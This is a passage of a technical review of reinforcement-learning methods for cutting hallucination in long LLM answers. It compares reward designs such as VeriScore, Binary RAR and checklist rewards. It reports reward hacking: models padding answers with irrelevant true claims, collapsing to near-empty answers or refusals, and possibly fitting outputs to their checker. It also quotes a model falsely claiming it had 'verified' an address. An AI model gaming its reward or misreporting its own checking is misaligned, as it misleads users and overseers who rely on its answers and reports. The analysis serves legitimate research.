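Chen and colleagues report that the average number of supported claims rose by 23%, from 23.5 to 29.0, but the six starting values in the table average 24.1, which would make the rise 20%. Unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8, so the trained model made fewer claims in total.

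LongFact and FAVA show almost no gain in detail, while Factory-Hard accounts for about two fifths of the total gain. Factory-Hard is also the only set where GPT-4o chose the original answers more often, so I suspect some of the added claims there were padding.

DPO had already achieved nearly the same precision, 67.8%. Reinforcement learning added about three more supported claims per answer and, above all, a much higher win rate.

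The printed answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York suggest how a model can state more true facts without learning any new ones. The original Llama names a false founder, invents a number of emergency visits per year, and lists the philosopher W. V. O. Quine as one of the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model leaves out the founder and the number of visits, but still mentions that the emergency department is one of the busiest in the city. It also adds the hospital's street address, which Llama had evidently learned but hadn't used. (Chen and colleagues write that the new answer omits the founding year, but the printed version gives it as 1736, where the original had 1738.)

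The trained model writes out its reasoning before answering. This reasoning includes the statement that the address should be correct "as I've verified it before", although the model had no search engine and had verified nothing. The answer also contains filler, including a second mention of the address and a statement that Bellevue provides services "contributing to the healthcare needs of the community".

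During training, the reasoning and the answers grew sharply longer at first and then leveled off. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model first learned to give more detail and then refined its precision and relevance. The reward's detail term probably can't explain this growth, because they set its weight to zero for their main model. A more likely cause is that the supervised stage had left the answers with so few claims that adding ones likely to be correct improved both the precision and relevance terms.

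### True statements that don't answer the question

Chen and colleagues trained the model with different weights on the reward terms to find out what each one contributes. The results are averages over the same six sets of prompts.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
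| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (main model) | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With the precision term alone, supported claims rose to 30.0 and unsupported claims fell by more than half, so the answers were not reduced to a few safe claims. But GPT-4o chose the model's answers only 43.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues see this as reward hacking, because some of the facts were less relevant to the question.

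When asked in an early experiment who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, that details about his work were "not readily available", and that it could say more about immigration law. It then listed many correct facts about the subject. A useful answer would have mentioned John Lennon, whom Wildes defended against deportation.

Adding the detail term without the relevance term made the padding worse. Precision and the number of supported claims both rose again, while the win rate fell to 36.9%. The detail term's weight was only 0.01. For an answer with 30 supported claims out of 40, that lowers the threshold for adding another claim from 73% to 72%, which seems too small a change to produce eight more supported claims per answer. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of the increase.

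The relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by only 1.6 points. At a weight of 0.1, winning the comparison adds about as much reward as ten points of precision. But the term is binary, so once an answer beats the reference, further padding carries no relevance penalty until it makes the judge prefer the reference.

The last row of the table shows the result. That model has 15.2 more supported claims and 6.2 more unsupported ones than the main model. About 71% of the added claims are therefore supported, slightly above the main model's average, but the win rate fell below 50%. A model that can change the subject can keep making true statements after it runs out of relevant ones, unlike GPT-4o when it had to write 400 words about someone's early life.

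Other researchers have seen the same padding. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a VeriScore reward, apparently without a relevance term. The model hallucinated less, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2 as it began to make irrelevant or trivially true statements. Amatya and colleagues, who trained their own version of the Meta model, found irrelevant claims in 36% of its biographies. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) included a relevance requirement in training to prevent such padding.

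### Rewards that did shorten answers

Rewarding only factuality can indeed shrink answers. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B with a reward based only on whether the evidence supported its statements. The share of supported statements rose from 21% to 41%, but coverage of the points a good answer should include fell from 46% to 33%. In early runs with another model, answers became much shorter within a few training steps.

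A reward of this kind might not penalize brevity, whereas the Meta reward gives a one-claim answer only half marks for precision. The models and training data also differed, so the reward is only one possible reason for the contrast.

Rewarding coverage alone lowers precision. In *From Refuse to Richness*, it raised coverage to 55% but cut the share of supported statements to 10%, less than half its level before training. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) also found that models trained to cover a checklist wrote longer answers with more unnecessary or false content. On one set of medical prompts, such a model's answers beat the untrained model's 10.6% of the time. When the reward also required each part of an answer to be both necessary and correct, that figure rose to 68.0%, with about the same coverage.

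Requiring each part of an answer to be necessary targets padding more directly than judging the whole answer at once. But it depends on a checklist of what the answer should contain, and the need for such a checklist also makes recall hard to measure.

### Reasoning models and long answers

Chen and colleagues also undertook the project because reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, appeared to hallucinate more, although they were doing much better at mathematics and programming. The researchers compared two reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, using the same six sets of prompts. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged the reasoning model's answer better.

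| Direct model → reasoning model | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 51.4% → 38.3% | 21.9 → 27.3 | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 55.0% → 44.7% | 30.7 → 27.0 | 55.0% |

QwQ shows the usual trade-off between precision and detail, but its gain in detail on biographies was small. Its precision there fell from 26.5% to 15.5%, while supported claims rose only from 10.1 to 10.7, so nearly all the claims it added must have been unsupported. DeepSeek-R1 had both lower precision and fewer supported claims than V3.

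GPT-4o nevertheless preferred both reasoning models. The win rate can reveal padding, but it is clearly a poor measure of factual accuracy, and a model trained only to win such comparisons might well hallucinate more.

Chen and colleagues suspect that reasoning models do worse because their training concentrates on mathematics and code and neglects facts. They didn't test this directly, but their own model shows that long reasoning and better precision can go together. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) points the same way. OpenAI worked specifically on hallucination in open-ended answers, and the thinking version of GPT-5 made less than a fifth as many factual errors as the older reasoning model o3. On biographies written without web access, OpenAI gives these shares of false claims:

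| Generation | Direct model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Older | GPT-4o: 5.6% | o3: 24.2% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 (main): 6.9% | GPT-5 (thinking): 3.7% |

Reasoning models still hallucinate more than others on *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests what models do when they lack the relevant knowledge. But giving a model more room to reason didn't raise the rate, and GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. The amount of reasoning is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, and training is a more plausible one.

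### Weaker results in later tests

Other groups have since trained models with the Meta reward, mostly to compare it with their own methods, and have generally found much smaller gains in precision.

- Amatya and colleagues ran about a tenth of the original training. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on AlpacaFact, and the number of supported claims fell on both. They stress that this shows what a tenth of the training achieves, not what the full method can do. Their version also lost about 18 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions.
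- *Only Say What You Know* tried the reward on five models, with GPT-5 as the checker. For Llama-3.1-8B, average precision barely moved, from 62.9% to 63.0%, while recall rose from 67.7% to 80.6%. For the other four models, the change in precision ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 2.
- Liu and Wang saw precision rise from 74.5% to 79.4% on LongFact and from 45.7% to 47.1% on biographies.

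The difference is most striking on Factory-Hard. Chen and colleagues report that Llama's precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8%, whereas in *Only Say What You Know* it fell from 58.9% to 50.1%. The starting points are so far apart that the two checkers almost certainly measure precision differently. The training questions and the amount of training may also have differed, so the results in *Only Say What You Know* don't refute the original ones, but they suggest that others should not expect a gain of 23 points from this reward.

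One possible explanation is that the model learned to write claims that VeriScore accepts. Chen and colleagues used different language models to run VeriScore in training and in testing, and different judges of quality, but the VeriScore method was the same. If it accepts a certain kind of vague statement too easily, a model trained on its verdicts will tend to write more such statements, and the test will count them as true. A shift toward well-documented facts would also inflate the score, since some of the "unsupported" claims that disappeared may have been true but hard to find evidence for.

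Chen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of fitting the model to one checker. They decided against human verification because of the cost, which they put at $4 per answer. Having people check 200 answers would have cost about $800, which seems little for a project that used 72 high-end GPUs, and would have done much to settle whether the model had been fitted to the checker.

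## Reinforcement learning that rewards only error-free answers

The Meta reward gives partial credit to answers that contain errors, and a model can earn more of that credit by adding safe statements. In October 2025, Chen, Asai and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI introduced a stricter reward that gives no partial credit, called Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR). An answer earns 1 if no retrieved document contradicts it and 0 otherwise.

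### One contradiction costs the whole reward

The training prompts came from real conversations with OpenAI's models. For each prompt, the researchers searched Google in advance and saved up to ten web pages. During training, the model writes eight answers to the prompt. A keyword search finds the eight saved passages most relevant to each answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole answer against them for contradictions. Because Qwen3-32B doesn't split the answer into claims, this check runs two to four times as fast as a VeriScore reward.

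Under the checker's instructions, omissions are not errors, and a claim passes if the documents neither support nor contradict it. The model would therefore lose the whole reward for a wrong birth year in the Lovelace biography. It might lose nothing for the invented medal and the school in Bath, because web pages rarely list honors that a person did not receive.

In the seven-claim example, if the claims are independent, the chance that an answer has no errors is the product of each claim's probability of being true. For four claims, that is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or 67%. The last column assumes that the checker notices only half of all false claims.

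| Claims made | Chance the newest is true | Chance of no false claim | Chance of reward with a lenient checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 98% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 93% | 97% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 84% | 92% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 67% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 40% | 66% |
| 6 | 0.40 | 16% | 46% |
| 7 | 0.25 | 4% | 29% |

An answer with no claims is certain to earn the reward. Adding a claim that has probability p of being true multiplies the expected reward by p, so no claim can raise it. The threshold for including a claim is 60% in Kang and colleagues' reward but effectively 100% here. With a lenient checker, each extra claim lowers the expected reward by less, but an answer with no claims still does best.

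The advantage of this reward is that padding an answer with true but irrelevant statements can't raise its score, whether that score is 1 or 0.

The reward also gives the model little incentive to improve a bad answer gradually, since errors after the first contradiction don't lower the reward further. Adding the fifth claim lowers the chance of success by 27 percentage points, but adding the seventh lowers it by only 12, because the answer has probably failed already.

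### What keeps answers from shrinking to nothing

Only the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its starting behavior, works against ever shorter answers. In the ICML 2026 version of the paper, Chen, Asai and colleagues show theoretically that their method makes answers with errors less likely but preserves the distribution of error-free answers.

When training maximizes a reward r minus β times the KL divergence, the ideal result is each answer's old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Every error-free answer has r = 1, so all of them grow by the same factor and keep their old proportions.

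Those proportions can still favor short answers. Suppose 10% of a model's biographies make only the first four claims in the table and 90% make all seven. Short error-free biographies are 6.7% of the total, and long error-free ones are 3.6%. If training eliminates every biography with an error and changes nothing else, 65% of the remaining biographies are short, up from 10%. So even ideal training can make the model's answers much shorter.

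In actual training, the model learns only from differences among its eight answers to a prompt. If each answer makes all seven claims, all eight earn a reward of 0 about 72% of the time, and the model then learns nothing about accuracy from that prompt. It learns mostly from prompts that get some short or easy answers.

### Half the claims, almost as many true ones

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. On biographies, the 8B model's claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 per answer. Its incorrect claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0, while its correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

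This result is the clearest sign so far that training can make a model leave out claims it would otherwise have made up. It is also less likely than the Meta result to come from the model learning to satisfy its checker, because the test used a stricter standard and a different language model as the judge. In training, a claim passed if it wasn't contradicted, while in the test it counted as correct only if the evidence supported it.

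The model probably learned to leave out doubtful claims throughout its biographies, not only to end them sooner. If true claims were spread evenly through the original biographies, cutting the text off after 13.6 claims would keep only about 4.0 true ones. Keeping 8.6 this way would require nearly all the true claims to come in the first 45% of the text. In Llama 2's biographies, even stopping at the ideal point lost 58% of the true claims.

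But average claim counts can't settle the question, because a model that refused to write about obscure people and wrote more about famous ones could produce the same averages. The 8.6 correct claims also may not all be among the original 8.8. In one published example about US states, the trained model drops false statements about Connecticut and Rhode Island but adds relevant examples of states named after royalty. To settle the question, researchers would have to record which original claims remain and where they occur, or compare the new biographies with the old ones cut to the same length.

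### Rival rewards and chat quality

The table compares ways of training Qwen3-8B. The first two columns show the share of claims that are false or unsupported, on biographies and on WildHallucinations, a set of prompts about people, places and other subjects, many of them obscure. The third column is their average. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model rates an answer above a reference answer, corrected for answer length.

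| Training | Biographies | WildHallucinations | Average | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Imitating its most factual answers | 75.3% | 46.5% | 60.9% | 55.7 |
| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.4% | 53.0 |
| RL, general quality judge | 80.4% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| RL, VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| RL, Binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 37.5% | 53.9 |

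(The claim counts imply that false claims on biographies fell from 71% to 37%, not from 76.2% to 45.8%. Probably the table averages the rates of individual biographies, so that short, inaccurate ones count as much as long ones.)

Rewarding general quality slightly increased hallucination. In one example, the quality judge raised an answer's score by only 0.1 after the researchers corrected its factual error. A model trained on such scores has much more to gain from adding detail than from being accurate.

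Binary RAR was only about three points better than the VeriScore reward on average, and the two were almost level on WildHallucinations. The gap was much larger in chat quality, where the VeriScore model lost 12.5 points and the Binary RAR model lost 0.8. The Binary RAR model's chat answers were shorter, but its win rate without the length correction also held steady, at 59.3% compared with 59.4%. Its average over ten tests of general ability, including mathematics and code, rose from 61.6 to 62.2.

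The researchers planned to stop training whenever any of these ten tests fell by more than 10%, so they used the same tests to choose when to stop and to report success. This makes the preserved abilities a little less impressive. But the stopping rule can't explain why the two rewards had different results, because the VeriScore model went through the same kind of check and still lost 23% of its AlpacaEval score.

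Several variants of the reward did worse on chat. One rewarded the share of claims that the documents didn't contradict, and the model learned to add true but less relevant statements. Another used a rating from 0 to 10 by the same checker, and the model learned to write in the style that the checker rated highly. The researchers conclude that Binary RAR works because it scores the answer as a whole and gives no partial credit.

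On short questions, the same reward gives "I don't know" a score of 1, the same as a correct answer. On PopQA, a set of factual questions about both well-known and obscure subjects, the trained 8B model declined to answer 55.2% of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers told the model to guess anyway, it was as accurate as before training, so training had not erased the facts.

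A model that always said "I don't know" would earn the maximum reward, and again only the KL penalty discourages this. The more usual rule for short questions gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages guessing instead, because a wrong answer scores no worse than abstaining. *KARL* (2026) tests this rule, and models trained with it never abstained on any of four question sets.

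### When answers collapse

Chen, Asai and colleagues found that a model trained with a KL weight of 0.001 exploited the reward by writing very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell. With a weight of 0.003, its answers stayed informative and it still hallucinated less. They don't name the model used in this test, but it was probably Qwen3-4B, because their main results use a weight of 0.003 for that model and 0.001 for Qwen3-8B, which did well at the lower weight.

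The safe range for the penalty therefore seems to be narrow and to differ between two models of the same family. A developer who tries this reward on a new model would have to monitor answer length, because the hallucination rate keeps falling as the answers shrink to almost nothing.

Reinforcement learning can also push answer length to an extreme when the reward has little to do with factuality. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions with no effective KL penalty (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, September 2026). A language model graded each answer against a list of weighted criteria, some of which subtracted points.

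In one medical run, the average answer from the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, shrank from 808 tokens to about one within 40 training steps. Its grader, LFM2 24B, agreed with stronger graders on only about half of the criteria. The 8B model trained with the same grader finished at or above its starting score, so a bad grader doesn't always cause a collapse.

On the legal and financial questions, the average answer instead grew from about 2,000 tokens at the start of training to about 4,900 at the end. By then, the 5,000-token cap was cutting off between 35% and 96% of answers, depending on the run. Plesner and colleagues did not test whether the extra text was useful. Scores based on a list of criteria tend to favor longer answers, so without a length penalty, we would expect answers to grow.

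Similar failures occur in other kinds of training:

- *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that a standard outcome reward shrank answers almost to nothing. The paper's own reward made them grow without limit unless it included a length penalty.
- In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026), every reasoning model trained with a penalty on the length of wrong answers collapsed, even at the smallest of three penalty weights. Rewarding brevity only in correct answers was safer but not completely stable.
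- *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a coding model that ended up writing four tokens where it should have written several lines. It had a 0-or-1 reward and almost never succeeded, so most groups of attempts scored 0 throughout and taught it nothing.

The coding case is the closest to Binary RAR because a long biography by a weak model will also almost always score 0. But an empty biography gets full marks, unlike an empty coding answer, so shorter answers after this kind of training don't show that a model has learned the limits of its knowledge. The biography results are persuasive evidence that it has, because the number of true claims stayed about the same.

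### A retest with little gain in precision

*Only Say What You Know*, by Luo and colleagues (May 2026), reports much less favorable results for Binary RAR. They trained five models with it as a comparison for their own method. The figures are F1@K scores before and after training, averaged over five sets of prompts.

| Model | F1@K | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 → 59.7 | 55.1% → 54.9% | 75.0% → 73.2% |
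| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 → 65.8 | 60.2% → 62.7% | 79.4% → 76.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 → 68.5 | 62.7% → 63.8% | 79.9% → 80.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 → 60.1 | 56.4% → 54.6% | 63.2% → 74.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 → 68.1 | 62.9% → 62.6% | 67.7% → 81.0% |

Only Qwen3-8B gained more than about a point of precision, and it lost three points of recall. Its precision on biographies fell from 30.7% to 29.6%, whereas in the original experiment it rose from 23.8% to 54.2%.

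The choice of metric can't explain this. With the original averages and K = 26, F1@K on biographies would rise from 0.31 to 0.43. It would rise for any other K too, because the total number of claims fell by half while the number of supported claims barely changed. In the retest, Qwen3-8B's biography score stayed at about 40 out of 100, so the retrained model must have behaved differently.

The training is the most likely reason the Qwen models were almost unchanged. Too strong a KL penalty or too little training would have this effect, and *Only Say What You Know* doesn't give the penalty's weight. Short runs can change a model very little. When Amatya and colleagues ran their reduced version of the Meta method, the average reward during training rose by only 0.014 in 400 steps.

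Llama-3.1-8B's gain of 6.6 points comes entirely from recall. The model must have written more true claims and more false ones, the reverse of what this reward encourages. The VeriScore reward is very different but produced almost the same result in this retest, so the cause is probably something the two rewards share.

The Llama models' recall may have jumped because of the extra training that Luo and colleagues gave them before Binary RAR, since these models don't reason before answering by default. The Qwen models didn't need this step, and their recall didn't jump. If the starting scores in the table were measured before that step, the Llama results are weak evidence about the effect of Binary RAR.

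The retest suggests that the original result depends heavily on the settings, but doesn't refute it. So far, only the team that designed the reward has reported the large drop in invented claims, and it used models from a single family. A retest that used the original penalty weights and included claim counts as well as F1@K would be more useful than another comparison of final scores.

### Refusing to answer

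A model can also decline to answer and so make no claims. This is the extreme case of shortening an answer, and a reward for error-free answers encourages it.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, with such a reward and no KL penalty. A long answer earned a reward of 1 only if the reference material supported every claim. To discourage brevity, they subtracted up to 0.2 from answers with little information.

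This deduction is too small to make most long answers worthwhile. A refusal contains no unsupported claim, so it would apparently earn 0.8 even with the full deduction. A detailed answer earns 1 if it has no errors and 0 if it has any, so it scores higher on average than a refusal only if its chance of being error-free is above 80%. In the seven-claim example, three claims would be worth making (an 84% chance of no errors) but four would not (67%).

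The trained Qwen3-4B declined to answer about 30% of the biography questions, and MiMo-7B about 20%. The table shows Qwen3-4B before and after the version of training in which the reward also covered a summary of the model's reasoning. The counts of true and false claims are calculated from the average length and precision.

| Prompts | Claims | Precision | True claims | False claims | Answers with no false claim |
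|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 | 5.0% → 44.2% |
| LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 | 38.0% → 73.0% |

As with Binary RAR, training removed most of the false claims from the biographies without reducing the number of true ones. But when the reward covered only the final answer, true claims fell from 4.8 to 2.7 per biography.

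On LongFact, where nine in ten claims were already true, the model dropped six true claims to remove about two false ones. The product rule predicts this, because an answer with 20 claims that are each 95% likely to be true has only a 36% chance of being error-free. The reward therefore favors dropping claims that most readers would want. Binary RAR's count of correct claims comes from biographies in which about 70% of the original claims were false, where cutting a claim is least likely to remove a true one. Binary RAR might lose more true claims on easier subjects.

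Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to keep answers informative. The first added to the reward when a judge found the answer more informative than the original model's, but this didn't make answers longer. The second rewarded the model for making as many claims as the original model. This made answers longer but gave the lowest accuracy on all three sets of long-answer prompts.

They also compared their 0-or-1 score with ordinary precision as the reward. Precision did slightly better on the share of true claims, but its advantage was limited when they counted whole answers. This suggests that a reward doesn't have to be binary to reduce hallucination, although it doesn't address the padding that Chen, Asai and colleagues found with partial credit.

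Refusal is also quick to learn. In MiMo-7B's training on trivia questions, wrong answers fell sharply within the first 40 steps, while correct answers increased substantially only later. But refusal can depend on the prompt. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues told the model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions in only half of the training prompts. When they left that instruction out of every test prompt, the model stopped recognizing such questions altogether.

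Whether a refusal counts as a success depends on the metric. Wang and colleagues count an answer with no claims as fully correct, so refusals probably account for about 30 of the 44 points in the last column for biographies. Under F1@K, the same refusal scores zero. In *Only Say What You Know*, methods that train models to abstain reduced Llama-3.1-8B's average F1@K from 61.5 to 24.2.

Under both scores, a refusal counts the same whether the model knows nothing about the person or is withholding reliable facts. In the seven-claim example, a refusal omits even the first claim, which is 98% likely to be true.

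## Training models to keep only the claims they are likely to know

A model that chooses claims one by one could keep true claims that a refusal or an early stop would leave out. Suppose the seven claims about a person come in a mixed order, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.40, 0.90, 0.60, 0.25, 0.95 and 0.80 of being true. The first five contain 3.1 true claims on average, while the five most likely to be true contain 4.2. But the model needs some way of telling which five those are.

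### Labeling the reasoning

*Only Say What You Know* proposes Calibration-Aware Generation, which leaves a reasoning model free to consider doubtful ideas but teaches it not to repeat them in its answer. The model labels each sentence of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then bases its answer on the reliable ones. The training works as follows:

1. The model answers 5,000 questions from Reddit that call for long factual answers, writing out its reasoning first.
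2. VeriScore checks the claims in each sentence of the reasoning. A sentence counts as reliable if the share of its claims with support reaches a threshold.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer. It keeps facts from reliable sentences and softens or removes those from unreliable ones, with instructions not to add anything.
4. The model trains on the labeled reasoning followed by the rewritten answer.

After training, the model predicts the labels itself, without searching for evidence. In a check of 1,000 examples, the rewriting raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%, and GPT-5 judged that 96% of the rewritten answers added no new information.

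The best threshold was surprisingly low, at 0.4 to 0.5. At 0.4, a sentence counts as reliable even if three of its five claims lack support. The threshold is probably this low because it was chosen using F1@K. By Lipton and colleagues' rule, the best cutoff is half the F1 score, or about 0.35 for these models. A threshold of 0.4 suits somebody who thinks a false claim does two thirds as much harm as a true one does good. A developer who considers errors worse than that would have to relabel the examples with a higher threshold and retrain the model.

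Smaller models had more trouble with the labels, so they got a second round of training from the largest model in their family. The small model writes its own labeled reasoning and answer, and the largest model computes its probabilities for each token of that text. Training then moves the small model's probabilities toward the largest model's, which corrects mistakes that the small model actually makes.

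These are averages over five sets of prompts, before and after training. Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, the teachers, had only the first round.

| Model | F1@K | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 → 66.1 | 55.1% → 65.0% | 75.0% → 73.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 → 70.6 | 60.2% → 69.7% | 79.4% → 76.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 → 73.1 | 62.7% → 72.5% | 79.9% → 78.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 → 65.1 | 56.4% → 64.1% | 63.2% → 72.2% |
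| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 → 71.8 | 62.9% → 70.4% | 67.7% → 79.0% |

Precision rose by 7 to 10 points on every model, compared with at most 2.4 points in the Binary RAR retest on the same models. The Llama models' recall also rose, but by less than in that retest, so the extra training they got beforehand probably explains the rise in recall. For Qwen3-8B, the first round cut recall to 73.1%. The second round recovered more than half of that loss but lowered precision by about one point.

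On biographies, Qwen3-8B's F1@K rose from 39.9 to 49.6. Precision rose from 30.7% to 44.0%, while recall fell from 65.2% to 60.9%. If few biographies reached the cap on recall, the model made about 7% fewer true claims and nearly 50% fewer false ones.

The three Qwen models' answers also became 56% to 63% shorter, while their reasoning shrank by only 3% to 13%. Recall fell surprisingly little given how much text the answers lost. If its answers had kept the same number of tokens per claim, Qwen3-8B would have lost more than half of its true claims. Perhaps much of the deleted text contained no claims, or the original answers had many more true claims than K, in which case F1@K doesn't penalize losing the extra ones. Counting the claims would show whether either explanation is right.

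The labels seem to matter. Training Qwen3-14B on labeled reasoning with the original answers raised its average F1@K by only half a point, and training it on rewritten answers without labels raised it by 2.3 points. Combining the labels with the rewritten answers raised it by 5.6 points. When Luo and colleagues randomly flipped some labels from unreliable to reliable, the answers got longer, and flipping labels the other way made them shorter. This is good evidence that the model uses the labels to decide what to include, although it doesn't show that the labels are correct.

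Training a model to select its claims can't give it facts it never learned. Giving Qwen3-8B documents to read, without this training, raised its biography score from 39.9 to 84.4, more than four times the gain from training alone. With both, the model scored 88.2.

### A checklist of facts the model already states

A model can also leave out facts that it knows, and removing doubtful claims does nothing about that. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, reward both accuracy and completeness. They sampled eight answers to each training question from the starting model, checked the claims against Wikipedia and kept the supported ones. Removing duplicates and minor facts left a checklist of about 11 items per question. The reward has three main terms:

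- Recall is the share of the checklist that the answer states correctly.
- Checklist precision is the share of the checklist items the answer addresses that it gets right.
- Truthfulness is the average score that a separate model gives the answer's claims. This model is a version of the starting model, fine-tuned on true and false claims from the sampled answers.

The weights in the main version are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Because the Wikipedia searches all happen beforehand, the reward takes about an eighth as long to compute as one based on FActScore.

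Unlike an ordinary coverage reward, the recall term uses a checklist of the model's own correct statements. Suppose a Wikipedia page about a judge contains 20 important facts, of which the model has learned four. A recall reward based on all 20 would encourage the model to guess at the other 16, because a correct guess would raise the reward and a wrong one would not lower it. The checklist contains only the four facts the model has learned, so the model can earn the full recall reward without inventing anything, and it loses a quarter of that reward for each fact it leaves out.

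A lucky guess can also get onto the checklist, so the checklist is an imperfect record of what the model knows. A model that picks a birth month at random has about a 50% chance of naming the right one at least once in eight answers. Training would then reward the model for guessing again.

The table shows how the terms affect Qwen2.5-14B. LongWiki is a set of HalluLens questions based on Wikipedia articles. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's LongFact answers to the original model's.

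| Reward | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 61.4% | – |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% | 67.2% | 72.9% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 79.3% | 63.3% | 36.8% |
| All three terms | 55.2% | 68.1% | 70.4% | 77.6% | 94.6% |

The checklist alone raised recall and slightly lowered precision. A model can satisfy the checklist without inventing anything, but the checklist doesn't discourage false claims about things it doesn't cover. The truthfulness term alone gave the highest precision but lost almost half of the recall on LongWiki. Using the two together improved precision and recall on both sets.

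It's less clear that the checklist is necessary. Li and colleagues also trained another 14B model with a cruder reward that combined FActScore precision with the number of claims.

| Reward | LongWiki F1@32 | LongFact F1@64 | Factory-Hard F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 50.7 | 17.5 |
| FActScore precision | 51.0 | 50.4 | 18.4 |
| FActScore precision and number of claims | 61.0 | 68.5 | 24.7 |
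| Checklist and truthfulness | 65.1 | 69.2 | 24.2 |

Simply rewarding more claims achieved most of the improvement in F1@K, but that metric doesn't penalize padding. In GPT-4.1's comparisons on LongFact, the checklist model's answers beat the starting model's 79% of the time, compared with 70% for the model rewarded for making more claims.

The checklist reward also includes a length penalty, since a model can raise the truthfulness average by adding safe filler. The penalty is zero up to 850 tokens, then grows steadily to 1 point at 2,048 tokens, which equals the maximum combined reward from the three factual terms. One more checklist fact adds about 0.023 points through the recall term, so past 850 tokens this gain exceeds the added penalty only if the fact takes fewer than about 27 tokens.

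The penalty seems to have been mainly a safeguard. During training, Qwen2.5-14B's responses grew from about 100 tokens to about 700, while the average penalty stayed close to zero. The responses may have stopped growing because they already covered most of the checklist.

Two example answers about the lawyer Amal Clooney show the benefit and the drawback of this growth. The original Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gives the wrong birth date, Oxford college and American law school. The trained version gets all three right, so the model had evidently learned facts that it wasn't stating. But the new answer is more than twice as long, and much of the added text is vague, including a section on criticism that doesn't name any critics.

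### Giving each claim its own reward

All the reinforcement learning methods so far give an answer one score, applied to every token. Training on the below-average score of the full Lovelace biography, for example, would make the whole text less likely, including the true sentence about her birth. The model can learn which claims lowered the score only from many such comparisons.

*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) introduces RLFH (reinforcement learning for hallucination), a method that scores each claim in an answer separately. The model being trained splits its own answer into claims, compares each one with Wikipedia passages, and labels it correct, correct but hedged, vague, wrong but hedged, or wrong. It also rates how informative each claim is, from 1 to 5.

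A text-matching program then finds the words that each claim came from and attaches that claim's reward to the last of those words. The training algorithm, PPO, uses a second network to predict at every token how much reward is still to come. PPO then makes tokens more likely if the outcome is better than predicted and less likely if it is worse. The penalty for the invented medal therefore falls mainly on the words about the medal.

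These rewards add up across an answer, so the value of a new claim doesn't depend on how accurate the rest is. The informativeness rating scales a claim's reward and its penalty by the same factor. A mistake about why somebody is famous therefore gets a larger penalty than a mistake about a hobby, but both claims become worth making at the same probability of being correct. A separate bonus for informative sentences discourages very short answers.

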